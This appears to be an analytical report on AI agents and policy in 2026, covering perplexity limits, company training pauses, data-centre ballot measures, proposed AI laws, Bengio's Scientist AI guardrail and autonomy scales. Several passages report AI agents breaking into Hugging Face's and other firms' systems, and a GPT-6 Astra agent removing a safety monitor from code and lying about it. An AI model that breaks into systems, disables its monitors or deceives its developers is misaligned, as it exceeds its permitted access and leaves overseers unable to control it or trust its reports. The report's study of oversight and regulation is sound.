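*OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports the scores that OpenAI published. I calculated the last two columns assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

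| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further major capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2 | About 50% |

The average is a geometric mean, so very low probabilities pull it down sharply. Pachocki argues that entirely new abilities appear as the score falls, even though the differences look small. He wants developers to agree not to cross a certain score until they have better ways to monitor what models are doing.

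Mint's *Explained* sets out several weaknesses that he lists himself. Companies test their models on different data, and OpenAI's figures come from internal code that its rivals do not have. The score does not correspond to any particular task. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, because some text is impossible to predict. The score also does not reflect improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason step by step before it answers.

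That last weakness matters most for agents, because a limit on perplexity alone would give companies no reason to choose advisers instead. A company could keep the same pretrained model, stay within the limit, and use reinforcement learning to make a much more persistent agent. A non-agentic system like Bengio's Scientist AI, which is supposed to predict very well, might exceed the limit. Pachocki proposes using other measurements alongside perplexity, and a limit based on those could account for autonomy.

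According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers say that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's head of AI says that companies' scores are not directly comparable. Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) thought the score was a good candidate for one of several measures, and thanked OpenAI for publishing figures that could help its competitors.

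### How far to trust the record

Almost everything known about these pauses comes from the companies that made them. OpenAI decided what counted as a frontier model, when the September pause started and which repairs were necessary. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic may eventually provide an independent account. Until then, outsiders can confirm whether a product is on sale, but they mostly can't tell how much training has stopped.

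The number of incidents is also uncertain, because companies have to look for them. Google's case took four months to become public. Anthropic's review found three break-ins. If each came from a single test run, the rate was one in 47,000 runs. At that rate, a company that checked 10,000 of its runs would have an 81 per cent chance of finding none. A few months without a reported break-in would therefore be poor evidence that the new safeguards work.

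It is also hard to say how much the incidents influenced what the companies did. All the leading companies heard about the Hugging Face attack, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with, a problem that also limits studies of Chernobyl. Other things were changing too. OpenAI attributed its first pause partly to evidence about Astra's abilities, which it would have had to deal with even without the attack. The link is clearest for the September pause, when OpenAI stopped work because of something an agent had just done.

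Five months may be too short to see the largest effects. Germany passed its nuclear phase-out law 16 years after Chernobyl.

### Whether anyone moved away from agents

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced that it will stop training models on long tasks or replace its agents with advisers. The clearest sign of this is that on 1 October OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning, the method that makes models better agents. Cutting off the internet reduced what the models could reach during training, which is one of the three sources of agency that Bengio and his colleagues identify, but it did not change the goal of the training.

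Product launches are better evidence of a company's confidence in agents than its statements, because a company that had lost confidence would probably stop releasing them. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, just over six weeks after it took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. The model's abilities had helped cause the first pause. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI disclosed in October that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. So the company was still using the model as an agent after two pauses.

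OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to giving something up. The model was finished or nearly finished and had a planned release date, and OpenAI held it back because of how it behaved. This meets the definition of restraint better than the training pauses do, since customers would presumably have paid for the new model. But OpenAI withheld one version of an agent and kept an earlier one, so it did not give up making agents.

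Anthropic's postponement also leaves its agents in place, since its current models stay on sale and the next one is delayed rather than cancelled. The staff who changed jobs represent a real shift of effort, but if their work succeeds, customers may trust agents more than they do now, and the incidents would have strengthened the technology.

OpenAI has responded to the incidents by relying more on AI agents. It used them to test its barriers in September, and its monitoring system includes automated investigators. It also expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. If agents become essential for defending against other agents, a company would need another form of protection before it could give them up.

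The companies had strong commercial reasons to contain agents rather than abandon them. Coding agents were their biggest source of business, and Anthropic's new shareholders expected that business to grow. None of the incidents is known to have cost either company much revenue. DuPont was in a similar position with chlorofluorocarbons until regulation was about to restrict its competitors too.

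## Polls, ballots and laws on AI

A company that would lose customers if it alone gave up agents has less to fear from a law that also binds its rivals. In November 2026, American voters gave legislators a reason to act by opposing data centres in nearly every place that held a vote on them. But most were objecting to the buildings themselves, and keeping a data centre out of one town has little effect on what an AI agent may do.

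### What the polls measure

In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Half said they were more concerned, and 10 per cent said they were more excited. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults that August, 71 per cent worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 61 per cent worried about the electricity it uses. Americans were therefore already uneasy about AI a year before AI agents attacked Hugging Face.

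Worry has not stopped people from using AI. In the same Pew survey, 62 per cent said they interacted with AI at least several times a week, and 73 per cent were willing to let it help at least a little with everyday tasks. Companies have little commercial reason to change a product if worried customers keep paying for it.

Polls also give little evidence of how much an issue matters to voters. An NBC exit poll in November 2026 asked about this more directly, and 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. The figure combines AI with data centres, so it doesn't show how many voters were thinking about the technology and how many about the construction of data centres. A voter could also call both AI and grocery prices major factors but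 choose a candidate on prices alone.

Polls on data centres give clearer results. An August survey by the news site Heatmap found that 75 per cent of the public opposed them in their own communities, as reported in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Some of those people might accept a data centre elsewhere, but in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 per cent favoured a temporary ban on new construction across Ohio.

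A large majority is not always necessary, or enough, to halt a technology. Opponents of the American supersonic airliner only had to vote down one year's funding. The closest thing opponents of AI agents have to that vote is local control over land.

### The votes on data centres

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centres. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 41, including 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Other trackers counted 45 or 46. By all these counts, almost every vote went against data centres. The clearest exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for large industrial projects. By 4 November, the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia had found at least 50 measures for the whole of 2026. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, reports that 46 of the 47 already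 decided favoured tighter limits.

In the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, 76 and 77 per cent voted for outright bans on data centres. Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, had banned data centres, including one that was almost ready to build, by 86 per cent to 14 in June (CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026)). Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) says that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the November measures. It also quotes an opposition group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. If that is even roughly right, the money did not help the companies much.

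Residents' reasons were mostly practical. They worried about electricity and water, noise from cooling systems and generators, land use, and strain on the grid. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida, told Mother Jones that utility bills and data centres came up at almost every door. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) also mentions a wish for local control. Campaigners in Black and Latino neighbourhoods objected that companies put polluting sites near them. These complaints apply whether a data centre runs agents or chatbots, and a company could answer most of them by paying for its own power station and building further from houses.

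Some of the measures were also weaker than the headlines suggest. Several in Illinois were advisory. One in Wisconsin requires voters' approval only for developments costing more than $450 million. Four Ohio communities banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. A Kansas measure is stricter. It places a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

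So far the bans have delayed very little construction. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that American communities have enacted more than 300, but that these have delayed only three developments, which total 2.3 gigawatts. That is equal to about 6 per cent of the additional 38 gigawatts that developers expect to bring into service by 2027. The article also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for small sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would fit under Ohio's limit.

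Bans could have more effect if they covered whole regions. Around Monterey Park, three other cities have temporary moratoriums on data centres and a fourth has banned them (Governing, 2026). A state ban would leave a developer far fewer places to go, but it is much harder to get. Campaigners in Ohio needed 413,488 valid signatures by 1 July to put a statewide ban on data centres above 25 megawatts on the November ballot (MultiState, 2026), and the measures Ohioans voted on were local.

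A real shortage of computing power would probably raise the cost of agents more than that of chatbots. If a chatbot's answer takes 2,000 tokens, an agent's task takes 2 million, and the shortage adds $2 to the price of a million tokens, then the answer costs an extra 0.4 cents and the task an extra $4. Customers might still pay, because $4 is little for work that would take an employee a day. Local opposition would have to block far more than 2.3 gigawatts before it pushed companies from agents towards advisers.

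### What the midterms changed in Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress and will take control in January 2027. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, who followed President Trump's lead, and that Democratic leaders have called for a bill. One of the new senators, Sherrod Brown of Ohio, made data centres central to his campaign and called his opponent "the face of data centers".

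The new majority can choose which bills get a hearing and can summon company executives, but passing a law is harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any AI bill must also survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a bill that Trump opposed would need many Republican votes. Londono, who writes for the Cato Institute, sees this as an opening for light regulation that both sides could accept.

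Opposition to data centres could supply some of those Republican votes, since Mother Jones reports that a majority of Republicans also oppose new ones near their homes. But these voters would mainly want lower electricity bills, and a member could satisfy them by making technology companies pay for power lines, without restricting AI.

Congress could also put a clause in an annual spending bill, as it does to stop federal regulators from considering edited embryos. A president who vetoes a spending bill risks shutting down part of the government. Such a clause can limit only what federal agencies do with their money. For example, it could stop them from buying AI agents that make payments without a person's approval, but it could not stop a bank from doing so.

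### Laws that count computing power

The strictest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both were still in committee at the time of the midterms, and they will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes them. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reports that Yassamin Ansari, another sponsor, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the Democrats' agenda "on day 1".

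The bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. The pause covers AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about twice that, so today's leading models would be well above the threshold. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or release a new one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Because the pause would end when these conditions were met rather than on a set date, a president could prolong it by leaving posts empty or end it early by approving weak rules.

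Even this bill would leave current agents on sale, because its pause on deployment applies only to unreleased systems. As The Standard describes it, the bill would also bar changes to current agents, with no obvious exception for repairs. If a company found its released agent breaking into other firms' computers, it might have to withdraw the agent or restrict it with external controls, since retraining would count as a modification.

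The permanent ban depends on what a system can do. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. Individuals who recklessly break some provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

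The precursor rule, read strictly, could cover many existing AI systems, because many chatbots can write a convincing lie when asked and a coding agent can edit the program that runs it. The new department would have to decide how much deception or self-modification counts, and that decision might affect agents more than the ban on superintelligence would.

An older Senate bill, S. 2938, comes closer to naming agents. According to the legislative summary site Congress Docket, its definition of superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation as one of several features, alongside superhuman ability. The bill's threshold for an advanced system is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders bill. *AI Data Center Moratorium*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, also proposes a national halt to building data centres, which would restrict computing power whatever companies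 used it for.

The European Union's AI Act, which is already law, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but does not have to stop training. The American bill would require a halt at the same threshold.

California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish and follow a safety plan and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

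California's definition of a critical incident shows that this kind of law is not well suited to agents. It covers catastrophic harm, and loss of control that causes death or injury. A break-in that injures nobody would qualify only if the model also deceived its developer to get around its controls, in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. So a developer could reasonably argue that it did not have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

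Companies can also comply with paperwork rules without changing what they do. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for the California law and kept a separate policy for its own decisions. He doubts that a rule could specify a risk report tightly enough to stop a reluctant company from gaming it. The reports still have some use, because he finds they often reveal facts that embarrass the companies.

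### Proposals from the industry

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a federal framework for testing the most capable AI models. Qualified outsiders would test them for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) notes that the proposal went further than Trump's executive order on AI, which did not make the tests mandatory.

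On 30 November, in the essay that announced Anthropic's delay, Amodei replaced this with a broader outline of five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI may improve AI, and a limit on how far capabilities may exceed safeguards. InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains that the risk assessments would cover training and use inside a company as well as products for sale. This would close a gap in laws that apply only from release, a gap shown when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing.

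The speed limit, the part that restricts agents most directly, would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. If the company finished a new model every three months, a 90-day wait would mean its researchers always worked with the previous model. Anthropic has promised to try a voluntary wait of only 14 days. The rule would not affect agents that companies sell to customers for other work.

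Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for careless harm even if they follow the rules. Few people outside Anthropic welcomed the plan, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception as chilly. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Casar answered, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," and repeated his call for a ban. thezvi agreed with keeping state laws and liability, but said the companies were already giving evaluators less than an employee's full access to protect trade secrets.

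Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each company promises four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it is not a law and names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

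One clause of the accord does address what agents did that summer. The companies promise to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Because the promise is about behaviour, it would apply to small models as well as large ones. But each company decides what counts as unintended, and nobody can fine it for breaking the promise. The accord also says it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. Congress could start from that sentence, since the president has already signed the accord.

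### An agent below the threshold

An invented product shows how these rules treat autonomy. A common estimate of the computing used to train a language model is

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens,

where the parameters are the model's internal weights. A start-up takes a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. That comes to

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

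The start-up then uses another 10²⁴ operations of reinforcement learning to train the model on long office tasks, bringing the total to 7.3 × 10²⁴. It connects the model to customers' email and bank accounts and lets it pay invoices for days without asking anyone. The product is an autonomous agent, but its model is below every threshold described above.

A second company trains an adviser with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The adviser answers questions and has no access to any account.

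| Rule | What triggers it | What it mainly restricts | Small agent | Large adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill, pause | 10²⁵ operations | Computing power | Not covered | Covered |
| Sanders–Casar bill, ban | Human-level or listed dangerous abilities | Capability | Covered if it shows one | Covered if it shows one |
| Anthropic's June framework | Being among the most capable models | Capability | Probably not covered | Covered if near the frontier |
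| Amodei's November principles | Dangerous capabilities, or use in AI research | Capability, and one use of agents | Probably not covered | Covered if near the frontier |
| White House accord | A signature | Paperwork, by promise | Not covered | Covered if a signatory made it |
| EU duties for systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the Commission | Paperwork and safety measures | Not covered by default | Covered |
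| California and New York | 10²⁶ operations | Paperwork | Not covered | Not covered |
| Local data-centre bans | A new building | Computing power | Not covered in existing buildings | Not covered in existing buildings |

The pause would stop work on the adviser but not on the agent. The rule could even encourage agents if companies respond to a computing threshold by building smaller models and giving them more freedom to act. The threshold will also miss more models over time, because companies can train small models on the outputs of stronger ones. The Sanders bill lets the head of the new department adjust the threshold each year. Lowering it would catch more of these small models, but also more advisers.

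Computing thresholds are a poor way to separate agents from advisers, but there are good reasons to use them. They were designed to identify the most powerful models, which can be dangerous whether or not they act alone. A company can estimate how much computing a model will need before training starts, and an inspector can check that figure against chips and electricity bills.

Rules about particular uses cover agents more precisely. The EU's rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, have not yet taken effect. They will require that a person can oversee, override and stop the system, however much computing the model used. These rules would cover the start-up's agent if it screened job applicants instead of paying invoices. A 2025 Illinois law goes further for therapy, forbidding AI to make therapeutic decisions on its own or conduct therapy with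 clients. A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan the AI drafts.

Illinois has in effect required AI in therapy to be an adviser rather than an agent. It could do so because therapists already needed licences and their profession wanted to protect its work. Paying invoices requires no licence and has no such profession behind it, although a bank regulator could require a person to approve payments above a set amount. A legislature would need many such rules to redirect the whole industry, since each would cover only one use of agents. But each rule could pass separately, without a definition of superintelligence.

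### The case against restriction, and the reply

The Trump administration mainly argues that the United States is in a race with China, and that strict rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," Trump said in September, and he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. In Executive Order 14409, he rejects what he calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out requiring companies to get a licence before they release new models, though the order includes some national security measures. Londono argues on domestic grounds that heavy rules would sacrifice innovation and that lighter ones could deal with the main concerns.

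Part of the reply is that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they learn from American models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that the methods spies could steal would be less advanced. They therefore think the United States could begin with its own rules and seek an international agreement afterwards. They wrote their proposals in about a week and call them tentative. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which estimated the gap in months, also concludes that the United States could act without an agreement, and adds that Chinese companies would not necessarily gain the revenue American ones lost.

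Amodei accepts more of the administration's premise. He wants to slow down at home and block China's access to chips, chip-making equipment and foreign data centres so that it can't catch up. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act as bills he supports for this purpose. Export controls could give American companies more time, but they make China less likely to trust an offer to slow down together. Representative Ro Khanna wants an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Casar says some in the technology industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international deal.

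The race argument is stronger against some rules than others. It is fairly strong against a long pause on all large models, which would stop American progress while Chinese companies kept working, even if more slowly. It has some force against a 90-day wait before using new models in research, because agents now do part of that research. It is weak against a rule that a person must approve an American company's bank payments, because that rule would give Chinese developers almost no advantage.

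## Whether non-agentic AI could take the place of agents

Manufacturers gave up chlorofluorocarbons once other chemicals could do the same job. Companies that gave up AI agents could fall back on chatbots, which already answer questions without acting on the answers. But developers usually train chatbots by rewarding responses that users like. Bengio's group wants to replace this kind of training, which it thinks can give a system hidden goals. Other researchers would keep agents but limit what the agents can do without a person.

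### How a Scientist AI would work

The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain a set of observations, and gives each theory a probability. An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates how likely the answer is to be true:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | observations),

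summed over all the theories. There are usually far too many theories to add up, so a neural network would learn to approximate the result.

The system could also serve as a guardrail, which checks an agent's proposed actions and blocks any that are too risky. Suppose an agent wants to delete an old folder from a company's server. The world model gives a 90 per cent probability to the theory that the folder is a spare copy, in which case deleting it has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing serious harm. It gives 10 per cent to the theory that the folder is the only backup, in which case the chance is 50 per cent. The overall risk is

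(0.9 × 0.001) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 5.1 per cent.

If the company accepts risks of up to 1 per cent, the guardrail blocks the deletion. A system that used only the more likely theory would have put the risk at 0.1 per cent and allowed the deletion.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how training could keep an AI predictor from acquiring goals. Before training, software would label most text as a claim that somebody made. If a builder writes that a bridge is safe, the system learns as a fact only that the builder wrote it, and treats the bridge's safety as a hypothesis with a probability. The system can then learn from what people write without learning to imitate them.

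The training also never rewards a prediction for its effects. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may frighten customers into withdrawing their money and so cause the failure. Rewarding the system for that forecast would teach it to cause bank failures. The Scientist AI would instead learn from a fixed collection of data. If the whole system needed to act, for instance to search the internet, separate code that people can inspect would do so, subject to the guardrail.

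### What LawZero has produced

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, in June 2025 to develop the Scientist AI. It started with $30 million and a little over a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Its main result so far is mathematical. The 2026 paper gives an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

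chance ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when untrained predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof is short, but the argument depends on C and R being small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate either directly.

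The researchers expect R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot, and widespread harm would require it to misjudge 100 risky messages to each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 1 divided by a number with 20,000 zeros. They call this figure illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence. But one system's mistakes often have a common cause. If a single blind spot caused all 10,000, the share could be close to 1 per cent.

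The other work that LawZero listed in late November 2026 includes a non-technical overview and experiments in which existing language models detected that researchers had disturbed their internal activity. None of it reports results from a trained Scientist AI. The 2026 paper specifies what the claim-labelling software must achieve but gives no finished method. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip-maker NVIDIA had donated computing power to train and test parts of the system.

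Bengio says a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it checks, which would require training on the scale of the leading models. He hopes to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for that training. Anthropic's share sale in November raised 2,700 times as much as LawZero started with. In an interview covered by Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio said he was increasingly confident that the approach would work within a reasonable time, but acknowledged that most leading companies were still pursuing agents for quick profits and lower costs.

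A guardrail could also make agents more attractive, because customers would have less reason to fear them. LawZero's 2025 plan was to adapt an existing model into a guardrail first and train a complete Scientist AI later. Its first product may therefore support the agent business rather than replace it.

### Limits on how much agents may do alone

In Keep the Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that nobody should build systems that rank high in all three of autonomy, generality and intelligence until their makers can guarantee they are secure. This limit would allow a driverless taxi, which lacks generality, and a chatbot that knows a great deal but does not act. Companies could also redirect their work by making agents less general while keeping their autonomy. That would be difficult for coding agents, because the programming skill that customers pay for is also useful for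 breaking into computers.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face rank autonomy on a five-level scale, based on how much of a program the AI model controls. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything the program does |
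| Router | Which path the program takes | How each path works |
| Tool call | How to carry out a function | Which functions to carry out |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

At the first four levels, developers choose the code available to the model, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. A model that writes and runs its own code can get around such limits in ways the developers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues also point to a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 approaching Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

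"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" reviews products and earlier research, and judges how greater autonomy would affect values such as privacy, safety and efficiency. It does not measure accident rates. The paper finds no clear benefit from full autonomy, although its own analysis says that more autonomous systems can be more helpful and save more time. Supporters of full autonomy expect it to help with problems such as climate change and hunger.

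Researchers disagree about where full autonomy begins. Mitchell and colleagues define it as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which could cover a coding agent if its test environment does not count as a constraint. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to AI that can develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of autonomy scales, says that no fully autonomous agent is yet in operation. Depending on the definition, a ban on full autonomy could therefore stop much of the coding-agent business or none of it.

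*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) avoids part of this problem by defining autonomy through the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats the level of autonomy as a design choice separate from the model's ability, and suggests certificates that state how much autonomy an agent has. A company could sell the same model as an agent that asks before every payment or as one that its user only watches.

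### Why tools tend to become agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, then a charity analyst, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates a good route but leaves the driving to the user. The best-known objection is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen. He argues that agents will earn more than tools and also become more intelligent.

The economic argument is that people slow the AI down. If a person's approval takes up half the time needed for each trade, even an infinitely fast trading program can only double the speed. The remaining delay becomes more expensive as the AI improves, so its owner has a growing reason to remove the person. People may also stop adding anything useful. In chess played by teams of people and computers, strong players at first chose most of the moves. Gwern says that by about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided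 the games.

A user can turn a Scientist AI into an agent by running it in a loop, as its designers concede, without designing a new system. The AI might even recommend this. *Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, points out that a tool asked for the best plan must consider all of its owner's resources, including the tool itself, and that the best plan may be to let it act.

Limiting permissions is one way to make it harder to turn a model that only answers questions into an agent by running it in a loop. The loop needs software to carry out the model's answers, and that software needs passwords, a bank account or access to other computers. A bank can refuse payments that no person has approved, however capable the model is. This works less well for models that anyone can download and run, because the user decides what to connect them to.

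Limits on training rewards could make the loop less effective. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the campaign website If Anyone Builds It, argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. A model that developers never rewarded for finishing long tasks should be less persistent when run in a loop. But a very good predictor could still predict what a skilled and determined programmer would do next, and the user could take that step. The guarantees in the 2026 paper do not cover misuse of the predictor or agents built around it.

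Gwern argues that systems learn better when they can choose what to do, such as which examples to study, how long to work on a problem or which experiment to try. But he also counts attention, the way a model gives more weight to some parts of its input, as an action. A Scientist AI could make that kind of choice without any power over the outside world. Choosing experiments is a harder case, but Bengio and colleagues think a system could use its predictions to design them and leave people to decide which to run.

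Gwern also argues that an agent can never do worse than a tool, because it can always choose not to act. He acknowledges that this assumes the agent has learned when to stop. The agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 had not learned this. An agent that causes expensive damage may earn less than a tool, even if it works faster.

### Which work advice can replace

An AI that only advises can replace an agent most easily when the job ends in one decision that a person can check. The table gives invented figures for the time a person spends on four jobs.

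| Job | Working alone | Approving each step of an adviser's work | Checking only an agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from a scan | 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Sales forecast | 8 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Answer to a research question | 16 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Software change with 400 steps | 40 hours | 20 hours | 2 hours |

In the first three jobs, the adviser saves as much time as the agent because there is only one result to check either way. A doctor also has to see the patient and take responsibility for the treatment. In TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, Bengio says it is a false choice to think we need agents to get AI's rewards, and he may well be right about work like this.

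Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the best models beat the average human expert on a set of more than 2,700 chemistry questions but could not reproduce published research. The models therefore contributed most reliably to science as advisers, a role that doesn't require them to act autonomously. That could change quickly if agents learn to carry out whole studies.

The software change is different because each step depends on the last. A programmer who approves each of the 400 steps separately, at three minutes a step, spends 20 hours. If she approves them in 20 groups, at ten minutes a group, she spends three hours and 20 minutes, which keeps most of the agent's advantage. The system would still be an agent within each group of 20 steps, but she could stop it before it started the next group.

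Human approval is a safeguard only if the reviewer is prepared to say no. Drivers follow satellite navigation without checking the map, and a doctor who accepts an AI system's every suggestion has in effect let it make the decisions. *Defining AI Agents* lists overreliance as a risk even at a low level of autonomy. An employer could test for this by occasionally inserting a wrong answer and recording whether the reviewer catches it.

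### What a switch would cost

Agents have sold best in software, where advice is the weakest substitute for them. Goldman Sachs expected Anthropic to take in $53 billion for 2026. If half of that came from agents, and customers would pay half as much for AI that only advises, switching completely would cost the company about $13 billion a year. Bengio does not expect a better design to be enough on its own. According to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he wants companies, governments and AI employees to stop the development of ever more capable systems.

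Customers would lose too, because a firm that makes 1,000 software changes a year like the one in the table would need 18,000 more hours of programmers' time, or about ten extra full-time programmers, if it replaced agents with advisers. If it kept agents but required approval in groups, it would need only about 1,300 more hours, less than one programmer works in a year. A rule that required approval at set points would therefore meet much less resistance than a ban on agents.

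Outside software, switching from agents to non-agentic AI would still be fairly easy, since Ramp's spending data suggest that employees start most AI work themselves. A hospital or forecasting firm that already works this way could require a person's approval without reorganising much. Doing so would be harder once it had cut the staff who could check the AI's answers.
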